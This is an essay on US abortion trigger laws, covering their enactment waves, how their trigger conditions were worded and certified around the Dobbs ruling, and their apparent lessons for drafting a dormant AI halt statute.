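# US abortion trigger laws as dormant legislation, and what they show about drafting an AI halt statute

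## What is a trigger law, and why did thirteen states pass one?

A trigger law is a statute whose operative rule takes effect only if a stated future event occurs. The best-known examples are the abortion bans that thirteen US states passed between 2005 and 2022, which nobody could enforce while *Roe v. Wade* stood. In that 1973 decision, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. The Court overruled *Roe* on 24 June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the bans started to become enforceable.

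Legislators could use the same form for a quite different danger by passing a dormant AI halt statute, which would stop specified AI training or development once somebody had established that a stated event had happened. The abortion laws are useful to anyone drafting such a statute because their triggering event did happen, between three months and seventeen years after they were passed, and lawyers then had to work out what the words meant.

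### Roe, Casey and Dobbs

The Texas statute in *Roe* made abortion a crime unless it was necessary to save the woman's life. Seven of the nine justices voted to strike it down. They divided pregnancy into trimesters and let a state forbid abortion only in the last one, when the fetus might survive outside the womb (a point called viability), unless the woman's life or health required an abortion. In 1992, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* dropped the trimesters but kept viability as the dividing line. Before viability, a state could regulate abortion as long as it put no "substantial obstacle" in the way of a woman seeking one. Under both decisions, a legislature could pass an outright ban, but courts would stop officials from enforcing it.

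*Dobbs* began with a 2018 Mississippi law that prohibited most abortions after fifteen weeks, well before viability. The Jackson Women's Health Organization sued on the day the governor signed it, and the lower courts, bound by *Roe* and *Casey*, ruled for the clinic (Aceves, 2022, *The Problem with Dobbs and the Rule of Legality*). Six justices upheld the law, and five of them, all but Chief Justice Roberts, also overruled both precedents. After that, a state needed only a rational basis for restricting abortion.

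The Dobbs decision gave states back the power to ban abortion, but did not itself ban it anywhere. A trigger law is a ban that a state passed in advance, to take effect if it regained that power.

### The device and its neighbours

Wallace-Wolf (2026), in *Law, the Rule of Law, and Trigger Laws*, describes a trigger law as legislation whose content applies only if some other legal act occurs, such as a court ruling. Aceves uses a broader definition that refers only to a future act. The broader definition is better for general use because the event that activates a trigger law need not be a legal one.

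Wallace-Wolf also distinguishes the trigger condition, which is the event as the statute words it, from the triggered content, which is the rule that then comes into force. In Louisiana's law, the trigger condition was a reversal of *Roe* or a constitutional amendment to the same effect, and the triggered content was the prohibition on abortion. Activation is the moment when the triggered content becomes enforceable law.

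The triggered provisions varied considerably from state to state. All thirteen laws had an exception, or at least a defence in court, for saving the woman's life. Five had one for rape, and four of those also covered incest. A doctor faced up to two years in prison in South Dakota and up to fourteen in Wyoming. The South Dakota Legislature's *Abortions restricted* (2005) shows that the state's act also repealed five older sections of the state code, and those repeals lay dormant along with the ban. Counsel Stack's *South Dakota § 34-23A-5* (2026) includes a note that attributes the repeal of one of those sections to *Dobbs*.

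By early 2022 Mississippi had several abortion bans that it could not enforce, for different reasons. One was a pre-*Roe* ban, an ordinary criminal law passed before 1973 and never repealed. It had no condition written into it, but *Roe* made it unenforceable. Aceves counts nine states with such bans, four of which (Arkansas, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Texas) later passed trigger laws as well. Another was the fifteen-week law, which would have applied at once if a federal judge had not issued an injunction, a court order that stops officials from enforcing a law. The 2007 trigger law was dormant because the legislature had written it that way, and no judge had blocked it because there was nothing yet to block.

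Trigger laws also differ from laws with a fixed later start date, because a trigger law has no set date and may never take effect. The Eighteenth Amendment, which brought in Prohibition, had a fixed delay: it was to take effect one year after ratification.

"In effect" can mean that a statute exists as law or that its ban binds people. For most statutes both happen at the same time, so nobody has to say which is meant, but legislators and reporters have blurred the two when describing trigger laws. South Dakota's act has the words "a delayed effective date" in its title, as though the only question were how long the delay would last. The official history of Louisiana's bill, in the Louisiana Legislature's *SB33* (2006), gives an effective date of 15 August 2006, although the ban stayed dormant for nearly sixteen more years. Morona (2019), in *What are trigger laws?*, wrote for PBS that Arkansas's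 trigger law "went into effect last month", when the governor had only signed it.

States also use trigger laws outside abortion. Medicaid is the joint federal and state health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act let states extend it to more people, with the federal government paying most of the cost. The Conversation's *What triggers the 'trigger laws' that could ban abortions?* describes a 2013 Illinois law that would end the state's part in the expansion if the federal share fell below 90%. By 2017 eight states had laws of this kind. Because the trigger condition is a number, there is little room for dispute about whether it has been met.

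The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact instead takes effect when enough state legislatures have passed the same law. Member states promise their presidential electors to whichever candidate wins the most votes nationwide, but the promise binds them only once they together hold 270 electoral votes, a majority. A state can therefore commit itself without the risk of acting alone.

The oddest feature of the abortion laws, which neither example shares, is that the thirteen states passed them while the Constitution, as the Court read it, forbade enforcing them. Illinois, by contrast, could have left the Medicaid expansion whenever it liked. After the draft *Dobbs* opinion leaked in May 2022, The New Republic found no other issue on which several states had passed laws to take effect only if the Supreme Court overruled itself.

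### Three waves of enactment

Illinois passed a trigger law in 1975, two years after *Roe*, but repealed it in 2017, so it is not among the thirteen. Other states passed weaker measures. According to Louisiana Right to Life, Louisiana's legislature has declared since 1981 that the unborn child is a person from conception and that the state will protect it as far as the Supreme Court permits. Such a declaration contains no ban that would take effect if *Roe* fell, so legislators would still have to write one.

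This may explain why *Contemporary OB/GYN*, citing the *New York Times*, reported in June 2006 that six states had bans that would take effect if *Roe* fell. Of the thirteen, only South Dakota had a trigger law by then. The count probably includes older statutes such as Illinois's, and perhaps some declarations.

The second wave started in South Dakota. In 2004 both chambers approved an ordinary, immediate ban, by 54 votes to 14 in the House and 18 to 15 in the Senate, but it never became law. The *Los Angeles Times* article *South Dakota's Ban on Abortion Looks to the Future* quoted one woman who thought the ban premature: "we don't have the votes there yet", she said of the Supreme Court. The next year the legislature passed a dormant ban instead, which the governor signed on 16 March 2005.

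Louisiana followed on 17 June 2006. Ben Nevers, a Democratic senator, sponsored the bill, and Kathleen Blanco, a Democratic governor, signed it (News From The States, *With leaked draft overturning Roe v. Wade, let's look at Louisiana's abortion*, 2022). In its last vote on the bill, the Senate accepted the House's amendments 27 to 0.

Mississippi passed its trigger law in 2007, after failing to pass an immediate ban the year before. JURIST's *Mississippi abortion ban bill fails as legislators miss deadline for compromise* (2006) reported that the two chambers could not agree on the terms of the immediate ban before their deadline, though Governor Haley Barbour had promised to sign it. In 2007, a bill about parental consent for minors reached the House Public Health Committee late on another deadline day. According to Our Tupelo, a member named Franks added an amendment there that would ban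 abortion once the attorney general determined that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe*. The Magnolia Tribune notes that Democrats, who held both chambers at the time, joined Republicans in passing the bill. North Dakota passed a trigger law the same year.

Then no state passed another trigger law for more than a decade. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who held the deciding vote, was willing to uphold particular restrictions but gave no sign of wanting to overturn *Roe*. He retired in 2018, and Brett Kavanaugh took his seat that autumn. Arkansas passed a trigger law in February 2019, and Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee did so later that year. Idaho and Utah followed in 2020, Oklahoma and Texas in 2021, and Wyoming in March 2022, three months before *Dobbs*.

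The third wave clearly followed changes in the Court's membership, but the link is weaker for the second wave. The New Republic connects South Dakota's law to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's retirement and the appointments that followed, but O'Connor announced her retirement on 1 July 2005, three and a half months after the governor signed the law. Mary Ziegler, a law professor whom Morona interviewed, gave a looser explanation that fits better. She thought anti-abortion legislators expected that the Court might change whenever a Republican was president, and wanted to be ready. The new justices were in place by the time Louisiana and Mississippi voted.

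### Why a dormant ban

These legislators could instead have passed an ordinary ban and defended it in court, or waited for a ruling and legislated afterwards.

The case against the ordinary ban was mostly about lawsuits. Before 2022 a state that passed one could expect a challenge within days, an injunction soon after, and an expensive defeat at the end. A trigger law avoids all of this, for the reason The New Republic gives: while it is dormant there is nothing to enforce, and so nothing to prompt a legal challenge. Elizabeth Nash of the Guttmacher Institute, which researches abortion policy and supports abortion rights, made the same point to Broadly in February 2019, calling trigger laws an easier way to avoid long and costly court battles. (The New Republic also thought that there would be no grounds for a challenge once *Roe* was gone. This was too quick. Opponents of the bans went to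 state courts within days of *Dobbs*.)

Some abortion opponents wanted a lawsuit, though. The Vindicator's *States prepare trigger laws*, from June 2006, describes a movement split between groups such as Americans United for Life, which preferred to limit abortion rights gradually, and others who wanted to challenge *Roe* directly while the Court seemed to be within one vote of overturning it. In 2006, a year after passing its trigger law, South Dakota's legislature passed an immediate ban designed to reach the Supreme Court. "I think the stars are aligned", the House Speaker, Matthew Michels, told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *S.D. House Approves Abortion Bill*.

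The Guttmacher Institute's *States, Supreme Court Take Action on Abortion Bans* records that opponents of South Dakota's 2006 ban gathered enough signatures to suspend it before its start date of 1 July and force a referendum. Voters rejected the ban that November. Johnsen (2009) opens *"TRAP"ing Roe in Indiana and a Common-Ground Alternative* with this defeat and a second one at the ballot box. Opposition to the ban, which was about to take effect, had organised within four months, while the state's 2005 trigger law, which had much the same content but might never take effect, stayed in the statute book for seventeen years, until *Dobbs*. The contrast is striking, though it comes from only one state.

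A trigger law cannot bring about the event that activates it. *Roe* was overturned in a case over Mississippi's fifteen-week law, which the clinic had to fight because it took effect immediately. The state's trigger law did nothing to bring about that ruling. States that chose dormant laws were relying on somebody else to bring the test case.

Joel Dykstra, the former legislator who sponsored South Dakota's trigger law, discussed it with the state's public broadcaster on the day of *Dobbs* (SDPB, *With Roe v. Wade decision and trigger law, most abortions now illegal*, 2022). The legislature favoured the ban, he said, but "we were barred by the Supreme Court from it going into effect", and the ruling removed the barrier. He was recalling events from seventeen years earlier. His account also explains why the ban was conditional better than why legislators passed it when they did, since they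 could have waited until the Court allowed such a ban.

According to Ziegler, the laws expressed an intent to ban abortion as soon as that became constitutionally possible. They also allowed bans to take effect sooner, because legislatures are often not sitting when the Court issues its big rulings in late June. South Dakota's was not sitting when the Court decided *Dobbs*. Governor Kristi Noem said that day that she would call a special session for further abortion measures, but the ban itself did not need one. The laws' long-run effect is less clear. Wallace-Wolf thinks it likely that *Dobbs* would have prompted many of these states to pass the same bans anyway, in which case the trigger laws changed little besides the date. That seems right for the states that legislated between 2019 and 2022, but it is harder to be sure about Louisiana and Mississippi, where the majorities that passed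 the laws in 2006 and 2007 had long since gone.

Another possible explanation is that nobody expected the laws to matter. The New Republic calls some of them semi-symbolic gestures to a movement that wanted a sense of momentum, and notes that South Dakota's could almost fit in a tweet. The lack of preparation in 2022 also supports this explanation. According to The Conversation, when Business Insider reporters asked officials in all thirteen states how they would carry out the bans, only one agency in one state produced a written plan.

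Still, legislators did not always treat the laws as gestures. South Dakota's legislators narrowed the wording of their trigger condition in the same session, through *House Bill No. 1266* (2005), and North Dakota's reworked a cumbersome procedure in 2019. By then, few people on either side saw the laws as symbolic. Robin Marty, who wrote a handbook for life after *Roe*, told Broadly that legislators were passing them because they now knew the Court would act.

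### The thirteen laws

The table below follows Nash and Guarnieri's *13 States Have Abortion Trigger Bans*, but corrects the date of the Texas law from 2019 to 2021. Aceves cites the law to the 2021 legislative session, and the governor signed it that June. The New Republic gives the same dates as Nash and Guarnieri for the other twelve laws.

"Automatic" means that the ban was to become enforceable as soon as the trigger condition occurred. "Certification" means that a named official or body first had to formally confirm that the condition had occurred. The 19th (2022) counts ten certification states, while Nash and Guarnieri count seven, apparently because The 19th includes the three states with a 30-day wait. Seven is the better figure, since the Texas statute, at least, gives no official any part in starting the wait.

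| State | Year passed | Type of activation |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2005 | Automatic |
| Louisiana | 2006 | Automatic |
| Mississippi | 2007 | Certification, then 10 days |
| North Dakota | 2007 | Certification |
| Arkansas | 2019 | Certification |
| Kentucky | 2019 | Automatic |
| Missouri | 2019 | Certification |
| Tennessee | 2019 | 30-day wait |
| Idaho | 2020 | 30-day wait |
| Utah | 2020 | Certification |
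| Oklahoma | 2021 | Certification |
| Texas | 2021 | 30-day wait |
| Wyoming | 2022 | Certification |

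## What event did each statute wait for?

The state bans were much alike, but their trigger conditions differed enough that a ruling narrower than *Dobbs* would have started some of them and left others dormant. *Human Life Protection Act or Trigger Ban*, a briefing the Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops wrote in support of the Texas bill while it was before the legislature, listed ten other states that had passed "essentially the same laws".

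### Conditions that named Roe

Louisiana's 2006 ban would take effect upon a Supreme Court decision that "reverses, in whole or in part," *Roe*, "thereby restoring to the state the authority to prohibit abortion", according to the official digest in the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 467*. Kentucky's legislators seem to have copied this in 2019. The clause in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for section* matches Louisiana's almost word for word, including an awkward phrase that makes the ban effective "immediately upon, and to the extent permitted, by" a listed event.

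Tennessee and Texas used similar language but added a reference to *Casey*. The Tennessee General Assembly's *SB1257* (2019) refers to a decision overruling "in whole or in part" *Roe* "as modified by" *Casey*, and the Texas Legislature's *Human Life Protection Act of 2021* uses "wholly or partly" instead. Nash and Guarnieri write that Arkansas's law depended on whether the Court had overturned *Roe*'s "central holding" in whole or in part. They describe the other six certification laws, including Oklahoma's, in the same terms, though several of those laws had different conditions.

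The Louisiana and Kentucky trigger laws used the wrong verb when they referred to a decision that "reverses" Roe v. Wade. A court reverses a lower court's decision in the case before it, but overrules its own precedent, so technically no later ruling could reverse a case that ended in 1973. A judge would be very unlikely to keep a ban dormant on that ground, but Louisiana's legislature still changed the verb to "overrules" in 2022. Kentucky's statute kept "reverses" even after an amendment in 2025.

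The phrase "in part" is a harder problem because *Roe* contained a right to abortion, a viability line and a timetable for what a state could regulate in each trimester, and the Court could discard any of these and keep the rest. Read alone, "in part" would start a total ban even if the Court dropped only the least important of them. The words "thereby restoring" the authority to prohibit abortion prevent that only if they are a second condition the ruling must meet. A lawyer could also read them as a description of what legislators assumed any overruling would do.

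The phrase "authority to prohibit abortion" is also less definite than it looks, because the states never lost all of that authority. Even under *Roe*, they could ban most abortions after viability. A ruling that "restored" the authority therefore had to let states prohibit more than *Roe* did, and none of these clauses specifies how much more.

Louisiana, Kentucky and Texas also added "to the extent permitted". This phrase may only acknowledge that the Constitution outranks a state law. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops read it more broadly, arguing in a briefing that Texas needed a law to ban abortion "to the extent allowable under the new precedent". The bishops supported the bill but did not write it, so their reading is only some evidence of what legislators meant. On that reading, an otherwise total ban would cover only the abortions that the Court allowed states to ban, and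 nobody could learn the limits of the crime from the statute. A doctor in Texas would have had to work them out from a Supreme Court opinion, at the risk of a first-degree felony charge.

### Conditions that named a power

The condition in the Idaho Legislature's *Criminal Abortion* (2022) was a decision that "restores to the states their authority to prohibit abortion", with no mention of *Roe*. This avoids argument about which parts of *Roe* have been overruled. It would also cover a ruling that gave states the power to ban abortion without formally overruling anything. The wording doesn't settle whether a partial restoration counts, but the absence of "in part" and "to the extent permitted" suggests it doesn't, since Louisiana, Kentucky and Tennessee had all included those words by then.

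South Dakota's condition was the strictest about timing. The ban would start on the date the Supreme Court recognised that states have authority "to prohibit abortion at all stages of pregnancy". The version the governor signed in March 2005 read "regulate or prohibit", but an amending bill from the same session removed "regulate or". The legislature gave no reason in the bill, but the obvious one is that *Casey* already let states regulate abortion at every stage, by requiring a waiting period for example. An opponent or an eager prosecutor could therefore have claimed that the ban was in force from the start.

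The Texas Legislature wrote its law to take effect if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* or issued any other decision that "recognizes, wholly or partly, the authority of the states to prohibit abortion". Wyoming's law, as The Conversation summarises it, also covered a decision comparable to an overruling of *Roe*, so someone has to judge which decisions are comparable.

### Conditions that required a forecast

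Before Mississippi's ban could take effect, the attorney general had to determine that the Court had overruled *Roe* and that it was "reasonably probable" that the Court would uphold the ban. Missouri's law had a similar test, although The Conversation's summary mentions only the overruling of *Roe* or a constitutional amendment. North Dakota's 2007 law originally depended on a recommendation from the attorney general that the ban was constitutional.

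Mississippi's test handles partial overruling better than the words "in part" do, because it compares the ruling with the actual ban, including its exceptions. The other clauses compare the ruling with a general phrase such as "authority to prohibit abortion". If the Court allowed only some bans, the question under Mississippi's test would be whether the state's ban was one of them. The drawback is that the trigger depends on a prediction about judges instead of a plain event, and "reasonably probable" has no agreed threshold. The prediction also concerns only the Supreme Court, which does not rule on whether a ban violates a state's own constitution.

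Utah's law required a binding court holding that would permit its ban, and the legislature's lawyer had to certify it. The condition did not mention *Roe* and, unlike the other twelve, did not depend on the Supreme Court. A federal appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its region, so Utah might have counted an appeals court ruling as enough while the Supreme Court was still considering the matter.

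Idaho's legislature also passed a separate law against abortion after a detectable heartbeat. *Penalties for Violations* (Idaho Legislature, 2026) says that the law's penalties would start thirty days after "any United States appellate court" upheld a heartbeat ban, wherever the case came from. More courts could therefore trigger this law than the total ban, which only the Supreme Court could trigger, but the heartbeat law was narrower.

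Kentucky's heartbeat law, also from 2019, has an even looser condition. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Effect of court order suspending enforcement* covers any court judgment "restoring, expanding, or clarifying" the states' authority to prohibit or regulate abortion, "entirely or in part". Almost any ruling in a state's favour would qualify. But as the section's title indicates, such a ruling leads to an application to a court about the law's constitutionality, a much lighter consequence than a ban. The loose wording matters less here because a judge still has to act before anyone's conduct becomes a crime.

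### A constitutional amendment instead

Most of the statutes would also take effect if the country amended the Constitution to let states ban abortion. Louisiana, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas, Idaho, Arkansas, Missouri and North Dakota all included this trigger. Nobody expected an amendment soon, because it needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then the approval of 38 states, but including the trigger had no drawback.

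South Dakota's ban depended on recognition by the Supreme Court, so after a constitutional amendment it would have stayed dormant until a suitable case reached the justices, which might have taken years. In 2019, North Dakota dropped its certification requirement for an amendment but kept it for a court ruling. That makes sense, because people can check whether an amendment has been ratified far more easily than they can agree on what a ruling means.

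Even the longer lists of triggering events had gaps. Americans United for Life (2021) summarised Kentucky's law as applying if *Roe* fell or if "federal law otherwise changes" to give the states broad powers over abortion. But an act of Congress giving the states those powers would not have met either of the statute's conditions.

### Five conditions and four outcomes

The differences between the conditions are easiest to see by applying five of them to the same four events. The first is the leak of the draft opinion in May 2022. The second is a hypothetical ruling along the lines Chief Justice Roberts proposed in *Dobbs*, which would have upheld Mississippi's fifteen-week law, discarded the viability line and left the rest of *Roe* for another case. The third, also hypothetical, is a ruling that overrules *Roe* and *Casey* but requires states to allow abortion when pregnancy seriously threatens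 the woman's health. The fourth is the actual ruling. No court had to decide how the conditions applied to the two hypothetical rulings, so those entries are judgements about how the arguments would probably have gone.

| State | Draft leaked | Only the fifteen-week law upheld | *Roe* overruled, health exception required | Actual ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | No | Arguable, and only in part | Yes, except in health cases | Yes |
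| Texas | No | Probably, but only in part | Yes, except in health cases | Yes |
| Idaho | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| South Dakota | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Mississippi | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

The leaked draft opinion already contained the sentence "We hold that Roe … must be overruled", but it triggered none of the statutes. Kentucky's clause required a decision, the Texas and Idaho clauses a judgment, and Mississippi's a determination that the Court had overruled *Roe*. South Dakota's clause used the looser word "recognized", but a draft circulating among the justices is not recognition by the Court. If the Court had issued the draft unchanged, it would have had the same effect on each statute as the actual ruling.

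If the Court had only upheld the fifteen-week limit, it would still have had to discard the viability line. Kentucky's lawyers would have had a good argument that this overruled *Roe* "in part". They would have had more trouble showing that it restored "the authority to prohibit abortion", because most abortions take place before fifteen weeks and the state still could not have prohibited those. If they had succeeded anyway, "to the extent permitted" would presumably have limited the ban to abortions after fifteen weeks. Even that line would have been uncertain, because a ruling that a fifteen-week limit is constitutional does not settle whether a twelve-week limit is, and Kentucky's statute does not mention weeks.

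Texas's ban would have been easier to trigger, because its catch-all clause needed only a decision recognising the states' authority "partly", but the ban's scope would have been just as unclear. Idaho's ban would probably have stayed dormant because its statute lacked the words "in part". South Dakota's certainly would have, since a state that cannot ban abortion at ten weeks cannot ban it at all stages. Mississippi's would have failed both parts of its test even though the state had won its case, because *Roe* would have survived in some form and a near-total ban would have had little chance in court.

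If the Court expressly overruled *Roe* but required a health exception, the "in part" problem would not arise, but a state's ban might be stricter than the ruling allowed. Kentucky's statute has an exception for serious, permanent damage to a "life-sustaining organ", which is narrower than a serious threat to health. The words "to the extent permitted" would give a court some basis for letting the ban take effect while exempting the health cases that the statute's exception doesn't cover. The gap would be smaller in Texas, where the exception covers a serious risk to any "major bodily function".

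Idaho's clause has no such words, so its ban would probably have started, though an opponent could argue that authority with a condition attached is not "their authority", meaning the authority states had before 1973. South Dakota's ban would probably have started too, because its condition concerns the stages of pregnancy, while a health exception concerns the reasons for an abortion at any stage. But South Dakota's ban allows abortion only to save the woman's life, so a law that was unconstitutional as written would have taken effect, and judges would have had to block it in some cases. If the Court had instead protected abortion in the first six weeks, South Dakota's ban would have stayed dormant. Mississippi's test is the only one of the five that would have detected the conflict before the ban took effect, because a ban without a general health exception would have been unlikely to survive.

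*Dobbs* met all five conditions. The Texas and Idaho clauses ran from the judgment, the formal order that follows the opinion, which affected when their conditions were met but not whether they were. Officials had little to work out. Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, did have to make a prediction. The Press Register reported her reasoning that *Dobbs* had made rational-basis review the standard for abortion laws and that the state's ban would pass it. South Dakota's code commission, in a note printed in the South Dakota Legislature's *Procurement of abortion prohibited*, records simply that *Dobbs* made the ban effective. In a court filing that August, the Commonwealth of Kentucky (2022) quoted the Court's statement that it was returning abortion to "the people's elected representatives".

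Tennessee's attorney general did not have to specify whether *Dobbs* had overruled all of *Roe* or only part of it, because the statute covered both. Slatery (2022) told the state's code commission that *Dobbs* had overruled *Roe* "in whole or in part", repeating the statute's wording.

### A second ban in reserve

Louisiana prepared for the possibility that the Court would allow only a fifteen-week limit. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 342* (2022), which the governor signed a week before *Dobbs*, created a separate crime of abortion at fifteen weeks or later alongside the total ban. It also required the state's health secretary to act on the ruling. If the total ban applied, the secretary had to order clinics to close. If the Court allowed only a fifteen-week limit, the secretary had to order them to stop performing abortions at fifteen weeks or later. If *Dobbs* gave the states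 no new authority, the secretary would issue neither order.

This handles partial overruling better than "to the extent permitted" does, because legislators wrote the lesser ban instead of leaving a court to narrow the larger one. But it was poorly executed. Both bans had nearly the same trigger condition, a decision overruling *Roe* "in whole or in part" and restoring the authority to "prohibit or limit" abortion. A fifteen-week ruling would have triggered both, and the total ban would again have been limited only by "to the extent permitted". The act also had a clause naming *Dobbs* by its docket number, but any decision that met that clause would also have met the general one.

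Louisiana's new trigger condition was also not yet in force when the Court ruled on 24 June, so the one from 2006 still applied. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2022), only a section on how to interpret the state's abortion laws took effect on signature, and the rest took effect on 1 August.

### Would Casey have been enough?

*Casey* partly overruled *Roe* in 1992, so it is a real decision to test these clauses against. The Court dropped *Roe*'s trimester framework but still barred states from banning abortion before viability.

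If Kentucky's clause had existed when *Casey* was decided, the words "in part" would seem to fit, because *Casey* dropped *Roe*'s trimester framework. But the justices who wrote the lead opinion did not consider that framework part of *Roe*'s essential holding, so a clause about the "central holding", like Arkansas's, would clearly not have been met. *Casey* also restored no authority to prohibit abortion, so if "thereby restoring" in Kentucky's clause is a separate condition, the ban would have stayed dormant. If the phrase is only a description, *Casey* would have activated a total ban in the same decision that forbade one. This is a strong reason to read the phrase as a condition, and a court probably would have.

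The wording in Texas and Louisiana is worse. The Texas catch-all requires only that a Supreme Court decision "partly" recognise states' authority to prohibit abortion, and *Casey* did so by confirming that states could ban abortion after viability. Taken literally, any Supreme Court decision after 2021 that reaffirmed *Casey* would have set off the Texas ban, though judges would be unlikely to accept that reading. Louisiana's 2022 change from "prohibit" to "prohibit or limit" has a similar effect, because *Casey* gave states back some power to limit abortion, including by a 24-hour waiting period.

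The declarations of policy in Kentucky and Louisiana have the broadest language. Kentucky's, as quoted by Americans United for Life, applies if certain decisions are "reversed or modified", and Louisiana's uses the same verbs. *Casey* modified *Roe*, and the Tennessee and Texas trigger laws describe it that way. Legislators presumably chose broad wording to cover every favourable ruling, but it also made it easier for a ruling that still protected abortion to meet the condition.

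### Drafting or luck?

Law professor Naomi Cahn wrote The Conversation's guide to the trigger laws, *What Triggers the 'Trigger Laws' That Could Ban Abortion?* (2022). On 8 June 2022, before the *Dobbs* ruling, she warned that if the Court changed its draft opinion, it might be unclear whether the laws' conditions had been met. In the version updated after the ruling, The Conversation found "very little ambiguity". The statutes' trigger conditions were the same on both dates, but by the time of the update, the Court had ruled and kept the draft's sentence overruling *Roe*.

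The clarity in 2022 therefore came mostly from the breadth of the ruling. *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* outright and left bans at every stage of pregnancy subject only to rational-basis review. That satisfied South Dakota's and Mississippi's conditions as well as the looser ones, so nobody had to decide what "in part" or "thereby" meant. If the Court had only upheld Mississippi's fifteen-week ban, whether the condition was met would have ranged from a clear no to a probable yes across five states with much the same aim, and any bans that took effect would have been uncertain in scope.

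The drafters chose well in making the condition depend, in nearly every state, on a formal, public act by a single body, so the authentic draft opinion that leaked seven weeks before the decision activated nothing. This made it easy to tell whether the Court had acted, but the drafters did much less to settle what it had to decide.

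## Who had to confirm that the event had happened?

Seven of the thirteen laws required a named official to certify the fall of *Roe* before the ban could start. *Dobbs* was broad enough to make this easy in 2022. But the seven statutes gave the job to different people and required them to confirm different things, and most did not say what would happen if an official declined.

### Seven states, not ten

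Nash and Guarnieri count seven states, and a July 2022 article in The 19th counts ten, the same seven plus Idaho, Tennessee and Texas. The article also describes the attorney general as reviewing the ruling in all ten states, but Utah's attorney general had no part in it. The 19th's June article fits the statutes better, because it lists only the seven states and ties the other three bans to the Supreme Court's judgment alone.

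Idaho's clause, like the Texas one, starts a thirty-day wait without mentioning any official. Tennessee is a little less clear, because the ABA Journal's *What are abortion trigger laws, and where do they stand?* counts the thirty days from the attorney general's notice to the state's code commission. Attorney General Slatery did write to the commission, but his letter may only have reported that the thirty days had started. Nash and Guarnieri also say that the ban needed no further action, so seven is the right count.

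In the other six states, nobody had to confirm the event. According to The 19th, the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect as soon as the Court posted the opinion on its website. Until a judge ruled on the question, anyone who had to obey or enforce a ban, such as a clinic's lawyer or a county prosecutor, had to decide for themselves whether its condition had been met.

The table shows who could certify in the seven states, when they did it, and how long the ban then had to wait.

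| State | Who could certify | Date in 2022 | Wait before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | Attorney general, governor or legislature | 24 June | None |
| Arkansas | Attorney general | 24 June | None |
| Oklahoma | Attorney general | 24 June | None |
| Utah | Legislature's general counsel | 24 June | None |
| Mississippi | Attorney general | 27 June | 10 days |
| North Dakota | Attorney general | 28 June | 30 days |
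| Wyoming | Governor, after a report from the attorney general | 22 July | 5 days |

Nash and Guarnieri instead write that North Dakota's Legislative Council, a body of legislators, had to approve the attorney general's recommendation. This appears to be the 2007 procedure, which the state reworked in 2019. Attorney General Drew Wrigley hand-delivered a letter to the Council, according to his office's *Attorney General Drew Wrigley Delivers Letter to ND Legislative Council* (2022). A judge later found that he had acted too early.

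### Same-day notices in Missouri and Utah

Missouri's ban was to take effect when the revisor of statutes, who maintains the state code, received notice. The text in Justia's *2023 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2023) allows this to be an opinion from the attorney general, a proclamation from the governor or a resolution of both legislative chambers. (Nash and Guarnieri mention only the attorney general.) After a court ruling, whoever gave notice had to state that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe* in whole or in part, so that Missouri could again regulate abortion as far as the ban did, and that it was "reasonably probable" that the ban would survive a constitutional challenge.

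Attorney General Eric Schmitt gave the first notice. The Columbian's *Abortion banned in Missouri as trigger law takes effect* reports that he was running for the US Senate and had promised to release the document immediately. The Click's *Missouri First State to Ban Abortion in Wake of SCOTUS Decision* (2022) times his statement at 9:22 a.m., and The 19th puts the certification less than ten minutes after the ruling. The document was a letter to the revisor, Opinion No. 22-2022. Sun Times News' *Missouri Attorney General Eric Schmitt comments following SCOTUS opinion* quotes the sentence in which Schmitt notifies the revisor "by issuing this Attorney General Opinion" that the Court has overruled *Roe*, so sending the letter was the legal act that started the ban.

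Schmitt also claimed that Missouri was the first state to end abortion after the ruling. It was at best the fourth, because automatic bans in three other states took effect when the opinion appeared.

Governor Mike Parson signed a proclamation the same day (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Parson Signs Proclamation to End Elective Abortions in Missouri*, 2022). The revisor's note under the statute lists both the proclamation and Schmitt's letter as the reason the ban took effect, so a challenger who found a flaw in the letter would still have had to challenge the proclamation too. The note mentions the finding that the Court had overruled *Roe* but not the finding about whether courts were likely to uphold the ban.

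Some legislators had meanwhile tried to give notice before the ruling. Missouri's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 37*, introduced on 9 May, a week after the draft opinion leaked, was meant as the legislature's notice that the ban would take effect once the Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs*. This would have turned a certification law into an automatic one. It probably would not have worked, because the statute called for notice that the Court "has overruled" *Roe*, and the Court had not yet done so. The resolution also left out any finding that the ban would probably survive. The revisor's note does not list the resolution, so it evidently played no part in bringing the ban into effect.

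Utah's legislature gave the decision to its own lawyer, the general counsel. The ban would start when the counsel certified to a legislative committee that a "court of binding authority" had held that a state may prohibit abortion at any time in pregnancy, subject to the ban's exceptions. Vote Smart's *Prohibits Abortion if Roe v Wade is Overturned by the Supreme Court* lists the Utah Supreme Court as one such court, so the counsel might have had to interpret a much less prominent ruling than *Dobbs*.

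The counsel, John Fellows, certified by email on the day of the ruling, and the Utah Senate's *SB 174 and HB 166 Now in Effect* reproduces the email. Fellows quoted the condition and the Court's statement that the Constitution does not prevent the citizens of each state from prohibiting abortion, and he named the justices who had joined the majority opinion. He reasoned that the condition was met because the Supreme Court is a binding court and its opinion allowed a ban at any time during gestation. The ban applied from "the time that this email was sent", but the hour does not appear in its text. Whether a Utah doctor committed a felony that Friday could therefore have depended on the timestamp of the email the committee received.

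The same email brought a second law into effect, a 2019 ban on abortions sought solely because of Down syndrome. That law required only a ruling that states could forbid those abortions before viability. *Dobbs* met that condition too, and Fellows explained why in one more paragraph of much the same reasoning.

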